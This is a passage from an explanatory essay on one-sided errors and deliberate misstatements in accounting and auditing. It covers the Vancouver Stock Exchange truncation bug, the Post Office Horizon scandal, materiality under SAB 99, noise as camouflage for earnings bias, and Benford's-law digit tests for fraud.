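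Selective detection probably doesn't explain all of Kinney and Martin's result. If the true misstatements balanced, auditors would have to have missed an understatement of profit of at least twice the material minimum at the average company. Managers would have had good reason to point this out, since the correction would have improved their results. But for the same reason, managers may have made their own one-sided search for corrections before the auditor arrived, like the one described in the previous section, which could also explain the result.

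More misstatements drop out of the record after the audit. Austen, Eilifsen and Messier (2003), in *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology*, asked Norwegian audit firms about the largest misstatements in 58 audits. The companies corrected about 65% of them. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, found a link between uncorrected misstatements and managers' incentives to meet earnings targets. If managers mainly refuse corrections that would lower profit, a researcher who counts only the corrections they accepted will see a weaker lean toward overstated profit than the auditor saw.

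Studies of restatements have a similar problem, because they include only misstatements that someone later discovered. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* (2022) proposes a statistical model that estimates the chance of a misstatement separately from the chance of its discovery. When the researchers applied it to three earlier studies, they found that this separation was important for interpreting the results. Caster and colleagues suggest a more direct method, checking every transaction in an account that has already had a normal audit. This would be expensive, but it would show which mistakes the normal audit missed and their direction.

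An auditor who finds five misstatements in the same direction can rarely assume that honest errors favour profit half the time. She would do better to ask how often misstatements of this kind, found by this test, favour profit at companies where nobody suspects bias. For many accounts she will have only a rough idea.

### An index that lost half its value

Computers change the kinds of mistakes companies make. In one study that Caster and colleagues review, manual calculations led to more detected errors than automated ones. Austen and colleagues found that missing or badly designed controls caused errors more often in computerised processes than in manual ones. A careless clerk will misdate some sales early and others late, whereas a program with a faulty instruction can make the same mistake in the same direction every time it runs.

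In January 1982 the Vancouver Stock Exchange launched a new share index with a starting value of 1,000. By November 1983 the index stood at about 525, although share prices had risen overall and the correct figure was about 1,099.

The National Law Review's *Why round when truncating so much easier* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s explanation from that month. The exchange's computer recalculated the index whenever a share price changed, about 2,800 times on an average day. Each time, it kept three decimal places and dropped the rest. If the result was 540.32567, it stored 540.325. Rounding to the nearest thousandth would have given 540.326.

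Dropping digits makes a positive number smaller or leaves it unchanged. If the dropped part is equally likely to be anything between zero and 0.001, the average loss is 0.0005 points. That gives a daily loss of

2,800 × 0.0005 = 1.4 points.

At about 21 trading days a month, 22 months contain roughly 462 trading days, so the index should have lost about 647 points. It actually lost 574. The estimate is about 13% too high, which is close given that it uses one average for nearly two years of trading. An average of about 2,500 recalculations a day would match the actual loss.

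Another newspaper report from the same month says that the computer calculated the index to four decimal places and then cut it to three. In that case, each cut removed a fourth decimal digit between 0 and 9, and the average loss was 0.00045 points. The predicted total loss is then 582 points, 8 more than the published figure. Some of that agreement is luck, since the numbers of trading days and recalculations are both approximate. Either way, the mistake is large enough to account for the missing half of the index.

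The losses built up because each calculation started from the previous result. The computer took the truncated index, adjusted it for the latest price change and truncated it again, about 1.3 million times in all. If it had recalculated the index from all 1,400 or so share prices each time, the published figure could never have been wrong by more than a thousandth of a point.

Correct rounding also introduces a small error at each step, typically about 0.0003 points (the standard deviation), but the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out. When independent errors balance, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 1.3 million steps it is only about a third of a point. When errors all go the same way, their total grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is how such small errors added up to more than 500 points. Nievergelt (2000) used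 the case in *Mathematics Magazine* to teach students how truncation errors accumulate.

Rounding can also produce errors that lean one way. Suppose the computer did work to four decimal places, and the exchange had used the usual school rule of rounding a final 5 up. The errors from final digits of 1 and 9 cancel out on average, as do those from 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6, but nothing offsets the error from a 5. The average error would have been 0.00005 points upwards, and the index would have ended up about 65 points too high. Programmers can avoid this by rounding a final 5 to the nearest even digit, so that it goes up half the time.

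The exchange hired consultants, who found the mistake. According to Slate's *The Deadly Consequences of Rounding Errors* (2019), the index closed at around 500 on a Friday and reopened the following Monday at over 1,000.

An analyst who applied the sign test to the individual recalculations would have found more than a million errors downwards and none upwards, a result with effectively zero probability if errors were equally likely in either direction. She could have been certain that the errors leaned one way, but she would have learned nothing about anyone's purpose. The errors also went against the exchange that made them, since it had an obvious interest in a healthy-looking index.

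### The same arithmetic as theft

Suppose a bank pays monthly interest on one million accounts and drops any fraction of a cent. Each month the average customer loses half a cent, too little to notice, but together the customers lose $5,000.

If dropping the fractions is a bug, the money stays with the bank, which gains $5,000 a month without anyone planning it. A dishonest programmer could write almost the same code, with one more instruction that adds each fraction to an account he controls. The customers' statements would be identical, with every error the same size and in the same direction. Slate draws the same contrast in its account of the Vancouver index, where the fractions vanished.

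An investigator would learn more from comparing the interest the bank calculated with the interest it paid out. The bug leaves payments $5,000 short, while the theft leaves the two totals equal because the programmer's account received the difference. The books can therefore look more accurate after a theft than after an honest error. The evidence of theft is the account that received the fractions and the instruction that sent them there.

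The fact that someone benefits from a payment error is weak evidence of intent by itself, since almost any such error leaves someone better off. In the honest case, the bank gains from every mistake. It would be reasonable to ask the bank why nobody noticed, or whether someone noticed and chose to say nothing, but its gain doesn't show that anyone designed the error.

### Shortfalls at the Post Office

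In Britain, the opposite mistake led to hundreds of wrongful convictions. People treated the effects of software bugs as deliberate theft.

From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. Horizon used its record of transactions to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the Post Office generally expected them to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

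In 2019 the High Court considered Horizon's reliability in a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. In the Horizon Issues judgment that December, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He concluded that the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust".

One bug that came up in the case created a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch. The screen seemed to stick, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the arrival of the cash four times. Its records then showed £32,000 where only £8,000 had arrived, a shortfall of £24,000. Like unrecorded payments in receivables, this bug leaned one way, because counting incoming cash more than once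 can only raise the amount that should be there.

Other Horizon bugs also produced surpluses. Second Sight, a forensic accounting firm appointed by the Post Office, described two of them in its interim report of July 2013. One affected 62 branches, where the largest surplus was £7,044 and the largest shortfall was £777. The other affected 14 branches and produced a temporary shortfall of £9,800 at one and a surplus of £3,200 at another. These two bugs can't show how often Horizon as a whole erred in each direction. The High Court had to decide whether bugs could cause shortfalls and whether they had, so it did not need to estimate the balance between shortfalls and surpluses.

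The cases that reached investigators would have leaned towards shortfalls even if the software's errors had not. A subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall had to find the money or ask for help, while one with a surplus had less reason to report it and no prosecution to fear. Customers' replies to confirmation letters are skewed in the same way, though with much less at stake. Developers of AI systems may face a similar problem if users report only the errors that hurt them. A later section discusses the effect of repairing those errors first.

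The direction of the discrepancies was therefore poor evidence of theft. Theft nearly always produces a shortfall. If a bug produces a shortfall half the time, a single shortfall is only about twice as probable under theft as under the bug. If the bug always produces a shortfall, as the one at Dalmellington did, a shortfall is about equally probable under either explanation. Several shortfalls at the same branch need not strengthen the case for theft, because one bug can cause them all, just as one sales forecast can affect several estimates.

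An investigator's view of who benefited depended on which record she trusted. If she trusted Horizon, she would conclude that cash was missing and that the subpostmaster had probably taken it, whereas the cash in the drawer would lead her to conclude that the subpostmaster was handing over money she didn't owe and that the Post Office was benefiting. An investigator has to establish the correct figure before she can tell who gained from a wrong one, and in these cases the two sides disputed what that figure was.

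Even people's behaviour could mislead. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, couldn't explain a shortfall that eventually reached about £36,000. She signed accounts that hid it and later pleaded guilty to false accounting. An auditor would normally treat such concealment as strong evidence of intent. Hamilton knew the accounts were wrong, but she had stolen nothing and was hiding a loss she feared she would have to repay. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021. Three years later, Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by law.

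An investigator could have looked for better evidence, such as unexplained deposits in the subpostmaster's bank account that matched the shortfall. She could also have asked whether the branch had balanced before Horizon arrived, whether Fujitsu's engineers had logged a fault there, and how many other branches had reported the same problem.

The public inquiry into the scandal, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume, on the harm to those affected and their compensation, in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could produce errors. Yet the Post Office, he wrote, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

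According to the volume, about 1,000 people were convicted and about 10,000 are eligible for compensation. Many of those eligible were never prosecuted, but had paid for shortfalls out of their savings or lost their businesses or homes. At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. Families linked at least 13 deaths by suicide to the shortfalls. Williams could not make a definite finding that Horizon had caused all of them, but he considered it a real possibility.

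## Materiality, and how deliberate misstatements hide among small errors

The Post Office insisted on exact figures from its subpostmasters, but the auditor of a large company can't, because finding and correcting every small misstatement would cost too much. She looks for material misstatements, the ones a reasonable investor would care about. Small misstatements can therefore remain in the accounts, whether they are accidental or deliberate.

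In the United States, the legal test comes from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *TSC Industries v. Northway*, which the PCAOB quotes in AS 2810. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Even the $40,000 December sale could be material if the company would have broken the terms of a bank loan without it.

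### From a legal test to working amounts

Before she starts, an auditor converts the total-mix test into amounts of money, because she can't use the test itself to decide how many invoices to check. Messier and Schmidt (2018), in *Offsetting Misstatements*, treat an overall materiality of 5% of profit before interest and tax as consistent with normal practice for public companies. For a company with $10 million of such profit, overall materiality would be $500,000.

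She tests individual accounts against a lower amount, which international standards call performance materiality and the PCAOB calls tolerable misstatement. If she sets it at half of overall materiality, which is also consistent with practice, it is $250,000. The lower amount allows for misstatements she doesn't find and for the chance that several accounts are wrong at once.

This allowance works better against honest errors than against deliberate misstatements. Suppose three accounts are each wrong by $240,000 and she misses all three. If the errors are independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, all three will go the same way only one time in four. Otherwise two of them cancel out and profit is wrong by $240,000. A manager who arranged the misstatements can make all three raise profit, overstating it by $720,000.

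The auditor also sets a third, much smaller threshold and doesn't record misstatements below it, which the PCAOB calls "clearly trivial". These must be inconsequential both individually and together, and if she is in doubt, she must record them. Suppose she sets the threshold at $10,000 and the company makes thirty errors of $9,000, all of which raise profit. She has then ignored $270,000, more than half of overall materiality. She needs a lower threshold at a company where small errors may tend to go in the same direction.

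She must also count what her samples imply about the items she didn't test. Suppose the company's customers owe it $8 million and she checks invoices worth $1 million. She finds six that are each $2,000 too high, so the sample is overstated by $12,000, or 1.2%. Her best estimate for all the invoices is

1.2% × $8 million = $96,000.

Each of the six errors is below her threshold for trivial errors, but the projected total is far above it. She adds that total to the other misstatements she has found.

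| Misstatement | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Invoices too high, projected from the sample | +$96,000 |
| Stock counted twice | +$180,000 |
| Warranty cost below the reasonable range | +$120,000 |
| December sale left out | −$60,000 |
| Total with signs | +$336,000 |
| Total ignoring signs | $456,000 |

No single item reaches performance materiality, and the signed total is below overall materiality. But another $164,000 of overstatement would bring the total up to overall materiality, and the auditor has to allow for misstatements she hasn't found. When the total approaches materiality, the PCAOB expects her to do more testing or have the managers correct enough of the misstatements to reduce the risk.

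The limits can also change during the audit. If profit turns out to be $6 million instead of $10 million, the 5% limit falls to $300,000, and the same misstatements exceed it. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, an auditor who lowers her materiality level has to consider how this affects her risk assessments and change her tests as necessary.

### When a small misstatement is material

Managers who know that auditors often use a 5% threshold can deliberately misstate figures by less than that. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes then-SEC chairman Arthur Levitt's complaint that companies "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as immaterial. SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99) in 1999, which gives the staff's interpretation and is not a Commission rule. In the SEC's announcement, its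 chief accountant described the bulletin as a needed reminder that introduced nothing new.

The bulletin describes a company whose misstatements together overstate its profit by 4%. The managers and the auditor conclude that the misstatements are immaterial because no item is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff reject that reasoning. They accept a 5% threshold as a first step, but see no basis in law or in the accounting literature for relying on a percentage alone.

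They list circumstances that could make a smaller misstatement material, such as turning a loss into a profit, keeping the company within the terms of a loan, earning managers a bonus, or hiding a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. For example, if analysts expected 50 cents a share and the company earned 49, an overstatement of about 2% would hide the shortfall. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 11* likewise warns that smaller amounts could influence investors where there are conflicts of interest, such as in transactions with related parties.

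Many of these circumstances also give someone a motive for fraud. When an auditor asks whether a $70,000 misstatement earned the managers a bonus, she is trying to decide whether investors would care about it, but she also learns who had a reason to make it. Some honest errors will push profit over a bonus threshold by chance, so she has to investigate further before concluding that the misstatement was fraud.

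The staff also say that intent doesn't make a misstatement material but can be significant evidence that the misstatement is material. Managers who deliberately change a figure presumably expect investors to react to the result, and they are well placed to predict that reaction. A note to paragraph 17 of AS 2810 likewise states that an intentional misstatement could be material even if it is relatively small.

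An auditor can sometimes infer intent from the size of a misstatement. The PCAOB asks her to consider whether managers appear to have developed a system for calculating an amount that will be immaterial. Honest errors don't depend on her materiality threshold, so if the threshold is $500,000 and a company overstates profit by $480,000, $490,000 and $470,000 in successive years, she should ask how it arrived at those figures. But she has to use the misstatements as she first found them, because if the company always corrects the large ones, those that remain will be below the threshold even when every error was honest.

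Small misstatements can also accumulate. If a company earns $10 million a year and records $100,000 too little depreciation on its machinery each year, it overstates annual profit by 1%. After six years, its balance sheet overstates the machinery by $600,000. SAB 99 tells companies and auditors to consider this cumulative effect.

Even an immaterial misstatement can be unlawful. American public companies must keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", and the SEC staff judge whether they have done so partly by how a misstatement arose. Insignificant misstatements from the normal operation of a company's systems generally don't break the rule. The staff are unlikely ever to consider it reasonable for senior managers to knowingly leave similar misstatements in place to manage earnings. Auditors must report illegal acts to the company's audit committee unless the acts are clearly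 inconsequential, and offsetting one misstatement against another doesn't remove this duty.

Under the staff's guidance, a small error can be material because of its character, but character gives managers a weaker argument for ignoring a large error. According to Moss Adams' *SEC statement on assessing materiality* (2022), an accounting firm's summary of later guidance, it may be difficult to conclude that a large error's character makes it immaterial. However, Messier and Schmidt cite research by Altiero, Kang and Peecher which found that auditors were more likely to consider qualitative factors when those factors made an adjustment less material than when they made it more material.

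### Adding misstatements with and without their signs

The two totals in the table answer different questions. If *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the effects of the misstatements on profit, the signed total is

*N* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + …

and the total that ignores signs is

*G* = |*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + …

*N* is the net error in profit, and *G* is the total size of the misstatements, regardless of direction. The ratio *N*/*G* measures how one-sided the misstatements are. It runs from −1, if every misstatement lowers profit, to +1, if every misstatement raises it. In the table it is 336/456, or about 0.74. Unlike the sign test, this ratio gives large misstatements more weight.

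An auditor who looked only at *N* could miss serious problems. SAB 99 gives the example of a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same material amount. Its profit is correct, but investors think the business is larger than it is. The staff therefore want companies and auditors to consider each misstatement separately before the total. They also advise particular care in offsetting a misstatement of an estimate against a misstatement of something the company can measure precisely.

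Managers can create the offset themselves. Messier and Schmidt quote the SEC's 2002 complaint about the company Waste Management. The SEC alleged that executives secretly used one-time gains from selling or exchanging assets to erase about $490 million of unrelated operating expenses and misstatements left over from earlier years. A signed total of misstatements near zero is therefore poor evidence of honesty if managers could choose what went into it.

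International standards discourage offsetting without banning it. Under ISA 450, other misstatements are unlikely to offset one that is material by itself, but offsetting two misstatements in the same account may be appropriate. Messier and Schmidt tested how auditors use that discretion. They gave 143 qualified German auditors, with an average of 14.5 years' experience, an imaginary client that reported a profit before interest and tax of €8.04 million. Overall materiality was €400,000 and performance materiality was €200,000.

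In one version, the client had overvalued one building by €824,000 and undervalued another by €704,000. Each misstatement was far above overall materiality, but correcting both would reduce profit by only €120,000. In another version, the €824,000 misstatement came from a customer's overdue debt instead of a building, so the two misstatements were in different accounts.

Some auditors had a medium-sized client with cooperative managers. Others had one of their firm's largest clients, whose managers resisted correcting what they called "very minor items". These managers would lose much of their performance pay if profit fell below €8 million, and full correction would reduce profit to €7.92 million. The table shows the share of auditors who required full correction.

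| Location of the misstatements | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | 68% | 68% |
| Different accounts | 96% | 74% |

Pressure made no difference when the misstatements were in the same account, where the standards already gave auditors a reason to let them stand. It did make a difference when they were in different accounts, but each of those two groups had only 23 auditors, so the fall from 96% to 74% amounts to five people.

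In another version, also under pressure, each misstatement still exceeded overall materiality, but the net effect was €380,000. When the misstatements were in different accounts, 92% of auditors required corrections that cost the managers their bonus, compared with 78% when the net effect was €120,000. So the net effect influenced these auditors even when each misstatement was large enough to matter by itself.

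Each additional year of experience raised the odds of full correction by 18% without pressure but lowered them by 15% under pressure. Messier and Schmidt hadn't predicted this, and they suggest that experienced auditors are better at justifying whichever conclusion they want to reach. In a small follow-up that left out the information about the client's importance, the 15% reduction shrank to 2%. The other results were similar, but neither experiment separated the effect of the managers' pressure from that of the bonus the managers stood to lose.

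The experiment used an invented case, but Ruhnke and Schmidt (2019), in *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements*, studied real adjustments at a large German audit firm. They also found that offsetting effects on profit were a key factor in what auditors decided to correct. Managers who want to keep an overstatement may therefore benefit from an understatement that offsets it.

### Noise as camouflage

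A deliberate misstatement may also be harder to notice in an industry where honest errors are common. The 2017 paper by Fang, Huang and Wang sets out a model of how honest errors affect a manager's incentive to misreport. It treats reported earnings as the sum of three parts:

*r* = *v* + *n* + *b*.

Here *v* is the company's true earnings, *n* is noise from honest errors, and *b* is the bias the manager chooses to add. The manager sees *v* + *n* but can't separate them, and investors see only *r*.

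The manager weighs what he gains from a higher share price against the cost of biasing the report, which includes the risk of a lawsuit and damage to his reputation. Let *x* be his gain when the share price rises by a dollar, and β the rise in the price when reported earnings rise by a dollar. An extra dollar of bias then gains him *x*β. The cost of bias is *cb*²/2, so an extra dollar costs him *cb*. He stops adding bias when the two are equal, which gives

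*b* = *x*β/*c*.

Noise affects this choice in two opposite ways. It makes reported earnings less informative about true earnings, so investors respond less to them (β falls) and the manager gains less from bias. But it also makes bias harder to detect, which lowers *c*. Fang and her co-authors call this the camouflage effect.

In a simplified case where investors know *x*, β is the variance of true earnings divided by the combined variance of true earnings and noise. The table uses this formula with *x* = 10 and invented values for *c*.

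| Variance of noise relative to true earnings | β | *c* | Bias chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.67 |

At first the manager adds more bias as noise increases, because the cost of bias falls quickly. As noise increases further, he adds less, because investors give the report so little attention. Other values of *c* would give a different pattern. In the full model, bias can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or move in one direction throughout, depending on the assumptions.

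To see which pattern fits, Fang and her co-authors studied US companies from 1996 to 2005. They used Hennes and colleagues' method to separate intentional misstatements from errors. Their main measure of noise was the percentage of companies in an industry with an unintentional misstatement in a given quarter, which averaged 2.89%.

Deliberate misstatement rose and then fell as the error rate increased. According to the researchers' simplest equation, the chance that a company was deliberately misstating its accounts in a given quarter was about 0.5% in an industry with no detected errors and 1.3% in one with the average error rate. It peaked at about 2.5% when the error rate was 8.1%, then fell to 1.8% at an error rate of 11.7%. Three-quarters of the industry-quarters had error rates of 3.6% or less, so most companies were in the range where more honest error goes with more deliberate misstatement.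 The same rise and fall appeared within 17 of the 24 industries, though the relationship was weaker after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between industries and for changes over time.

They also tested the two effects separately. Share prices responded slightly less to earnings surprises in industries with more errors. The camouflage effect looked stronger. Among companies that had deliberately misstated their accounts, each extra percentage point in the industry's error rate raised the odds of escaping detection for another quarter by about 37%. This test includes only misstatements that were eventually discovered, so it can't measure how many never were.

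The measures of bias and noise have a related weakness, because both come from restatements. If regulators examined one industry closely, they might find more errors and more fraud there even if neither had become more common. Mislabeled restatements could also make the two rates rise together. Fang and her co-authors therefore also measured noise by the number of items in a company's accounts and its exposure to complicated accounting rules, and bias by how often the company met analysts' forecasts or beat them by no more than a cent. The hump remained, but they acknowledge that intent is hard to measure and that something else could still explain the relationship.

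For an auditor, the model's most doubtful assumption is that honest errors average zero. If they do, and she can establish the true earnings for many independent reports, the average difference between reported and true earnings will approach the average bias, because the noise tends to cancel out. But the previous section described honest errors that tend to go in one direction. If *n* averages +$50,000, honest reports will look, on average, as though managers had deliberately added $50,000.

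### A threshold for automated decisions

Auditors' methods for adding up small misstatements could also help people who review automated decisions, because an AI system can repeat a small error a million times. For example, a system might settle a million refund claims a month for a retailer. Its errors on individual claims are typically about $20 in either direction, but on average it underpays by 40 cents. A reviewer checking claims one by one would dismiss 40 cents as trivial, even though customers lose $400,000 a month in total.

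The signed total reveals the lean. If errors on different claims are independent, random variation in the monthly total is only about

$20 × √1,000,000 = $20,000,

so a shortfall of $400,000 is twenty times the typical random variation. The total that ignores signs would be about $16 million, assuming the errors follow a bell curve, and removing the lean would reduce it by only about $3,000. That figure shows that the system is inaccurate, but it says almost nothing about who benefits.

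The reviewer needs the correct refund for each claim she checks, so she may be able to check only a sample. With 10,000 claims, her projected shortfall would still average about $400,000, but with random variation of about $200,000. She could easily miss the shortfall or misjudge its size. She would need about 160,000 claims to reduce that variation to $50,000.

A threshold also needs a unit of harm. Refund errors can be measured in dollars, but a system that decides who gets a loan can wrongly refuse one applicant and wrongly accept another, and those mistakes harm different people in different ways. Someone has to decide how to weigh them, preferably before seeing which direction the errors tend to go. Even with refunds, overpaying one customer doesn't compensate another. The retailer would therefore need a limit on the harm to any one customer as well as a limit on the signed total, much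 as auditors consider each misstatement separately before adding them up.

The period over which errors are added up also matters. A limit of $500,000 a month would never catch this system, even though the system would cost customers $4.8 million over a year. A running total would catch it, since random variation over twelve months would be only about $69,000. But if the system underpaid customers for six months and overpaid them by the same amount for the next six, the running total would return to roughly zero, so the reviewer would have to keep the monthly totals as well.

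## Benford's law and the analysis of digits

The reviewer could find the lean in the refund system only by knowing the correct refund for each claim she checked. Auditors can also run tests without knowing the correct figures, by counting how often each digit appears in the recorded amounts and comparing the counts with the pattern that genuine amounts usually follow.

### Why so many numbers begin with 1

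In 1881 the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of books of logarithms, which covered numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the rest. The physicist Frank Benford confirmed the pattern in 1938 in more than 20 sets of data, according to Shao, Lu and Yang's *Benford's Curse* (2025). Under Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

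The same formula gives the probability of each pair of leading digits. The probability that the second digit is zero is the sum of the probabilities for 10, 20, …, 90, or log₁₀(1 + 1/10) + log₁₀(1 + 1/20) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/90).

| Digit | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12.0% |
| 1 | 30.1% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 9.7% |
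| 6 | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 8.5% |

Steady growth produces this pattern. If a company's sales start at $1 million and grow by 10% a year, they take a little over seven years to reach $2 million, and the figure begins with 1 throughout. Going from $9 million to $10 million takes only about 13 months. Growing from $1 million to $10 million takes about 24 years, so the figure begins with 1 30% of the time.

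The pattern also holds after a change of currency. Suppose a company converts its accounts at a rate that doubles every amount. Every number that began with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 now begins with 1. Under Benford's law, 30.1% of the original amounts begin with one of those five digits, which is exactly the share that should begin with 1. If all nine digits had been equally common before the conversion, 56% of the converted amounts would begin with 1, so the digits would no longer be equally common.

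Only some data can be expected to follow Benford's law. Linville's *The Problem Of False Negative Results In The Use Of Digit Analysis* lists three conditions: the numbers measure the sizes of similar things, they have no built-in minimum or maximum other than zero, and they aren't assigned as labels, as telephone numbers are. Sales invoices usually qualify, but the heights of adults in centimetres don't, because nearly all begin with 1.

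### Payments below an approval limit

Suppose a company requires a second signature on any payment of $5,000 or more, and a manager avoids this by splitting large bills into payments between $4,000 and $4,999. Of the company's 1,000 payments, 100 are his, and the other 900 follow Benford's law.

| First digit | Expected payments | Actual payments | (Actual − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
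| 1 | 301.0 | 271 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 176.1 | 159 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 124.9 | 113 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 187 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 71 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 66.9 | 60 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 52 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 46 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 45.8 | 41 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to the chi-square statistic, which is about 93. If the payments followed Benford's law and were independent of each other, the statistic would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time. The auditor can be confident that something has disturbed the digits, and the table points her to the payments that begin with 4.

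Chi-square grows with the number of payments. If only 1% of the payments were the manager's, the statistic would be about 0.9 for 1,000 payments and about 930 for a million. *Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) studies the numerical weights inside AI models, many of which closely follow the law. It notes that with large samples, such tests tend to reject the law even when departures from it are too small to matter.

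The mean absolute deviation avoids this problem. It is the average gap between the actual and expected shares, ignoring signs:

MAD = (1/9) × Σ |actual share − expected share|.

The gap is 2.0 percentage points in the table, and would be 0.2 points if 1% of the payments were the manager's, regardless of the total number of payments. But this figure has no probability attached, so the auditor has to judge from similar accounts how large a gap deserves her attention.

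Staff at the healthcare company HealthSouth used a limit in much the same way. They knew that the auditors tested only ledger entries of $5,000 or more, so they split their overstatements of profit into about half a million smaller entries a year. The accounting professor Mark Nigrini simulated the scheme in *Using Benford's Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (Journal of Accountancy, 2022). He added 49,000 invented entries, spread evenly between $2,000 and $4,999, to 493,621 genuine entries from 29 organisations.

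Nigrini looked at the first two digits together, which gives 90 possible pairs from 10 to 99. He marked each pair as more or less common than the law predicts and counted the runs, which are unbroken stretches of pairs with the same mark. Genuine entries should switch between the two marks often, and his had 37 runs. The invented entries made the pairs from 20 to 49 more common, which cut the number of runs to 19. When he added another 49,000 invented entries, it fell to 11. In his experience, 35 or fewer runs is a warning sign. He admits he had the benefit of hindsight, since he knew which range the fraudsters had used. The method works best when the invented amounts are numerous and fall within a narrow range.

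### A test that drops the sign

Before counting, an analyst removes any minus sign and ignores the decimal point, so 1,805, 0.018 and −1.80 all count as 18. A charge and a refund of the same size therefore look identical, because a digit test discards the sign, which the signed total in the previous section depended on.

In the approval-limit example, the surplus of 4s doesn't show who gained. The manager may be paying a company he secretly owns, or paying honest suppliers and avoiding a slow colleague. Often there is no wrongdoing. Nigrini also tested 189,470 invoices from an electricity company and followed up the four largest surpluses, none of which came from fraud by suppliers. One came from 6,022 refunds of $50 deposits to customers who had cancelled their service. Another came from 2,263 bills for $1,153.35, because two suppliers invoiced the company every time it needed certain items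 instead of selling them in bulk.

A digit test can also miss misstatements that all favour one side. If a manager inflates every sale by 20%, the sales still follow Benford's law, because multiplying the whole list by 1.2 has the same effect on the digits as changing the currency.

### Profits just above a round number

Digits can indicate which way a figure was changed if the analyst knows what the figure measures and which way its author would want to move it. A profit of $2.0 million sounds much better than one of $1.9 million, so managers who want to report higher profits have a reason to raise a figure just below $2 million to $2 million or slightly more, which replaces a 9 in the second digit with a 0.

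Carslaw (1988), in *Anomalies in Income Numbers*, found this pattern in the profits of New Zealand companies, with more zeros and fewer nines than expected as the second digit. Thomas (1989), in *Unusual Patterns in Reported Earnings*, found smaller departures from the expected frequencies among American companies. Companies with profits again showed too many zeros and too few nines, but those with losses showed the reverse. A loss of $1.9 million sounds better than a loss of $2.0 million, so companies seem to have avoided the round number when it made them look worse.

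The reversal is stronger evidence than the surplus of zeros. An accountant who likes round numbers would produce extra zeros in both profits and losses, whereas someone trying to make the company look better would produce extra zeros in profits and extra nines in losses. This need not be fraud, since a company can reach $2 million in profit by choosing estimates within their reasonable ranges or by postponing an advertising campaign until January.

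Guan, Skousen and Wetzel (2005), in *Unusual Patterns in Reported Earnings*, found further evidence of rounding at American companies, sometimes in the third or fourth digit. Joseph Grundfest and a co-author studied earnings per share, which companies usually report in whole cents. Because 12.4 cents rounds down to 12 and 12.5 rounds up to 13, a company with a 4 in the tenths-of-a-cent place needs only a small increase to report another cent. In almost 489,000 quarterly results from 1980 to 2006, 4 appeared there 8.5% of the time instead of the expected 10%, according to a press report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*.

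If the results were independent, random variation in a sample of that size would be only about 0.04 percentage points, so chance can't explain the missing 4s. The 4s were scarcest at companies whose results were close to analysts' forecasts, where a cent mattered most. Companies that later restated their earnings or faced charges of accounting violations also reported significantly fewer 4s. Mother Jones' *Earnings Manipulation for Pros* quotes Grundfest's view that the pattern "appears to be a leading indicator" of accounting trouble.

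However, it is a poor guide to any one company. The 22,000 companies in the study averaged about 22 results each, and an honest company with 22 results has about a 10% chance of reporting no 4s.

### Missed frauds and false alarms

Linville tested how much invented data had to be present for digit tests to detect it. He asked 101 graduate accounting students to make up invoice amounts, then mixed their 2,525 amounts with growing numbers of "clean" ones that he had constructed to fit Benford's law exactly. At the 5% significance level, the tests detected the invented amounts when they made up 14.3% of the total but not when they made up 12.5%. At the 10% significance level, the tests still detected them at 11.1% of the total but not at 10%. He then ran ten more trials with 1,000 invented amounts among 8,000, and the tests failed to detect them in all ten.

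The chi-square formula helps explain why these invented invoices were so much harder to find than the manager's payments. Let *n* be the number of amounts, *f* the share that is suspicious, *s* the share of the suspicious amounts that begin with a given digit, and *p* the share that Benford's law predicts. If the other amounts fit the law exactly, then

χ² = *n* × *f*² × *D*, where *D* = Σ (*s* − *p*)²/*p*.

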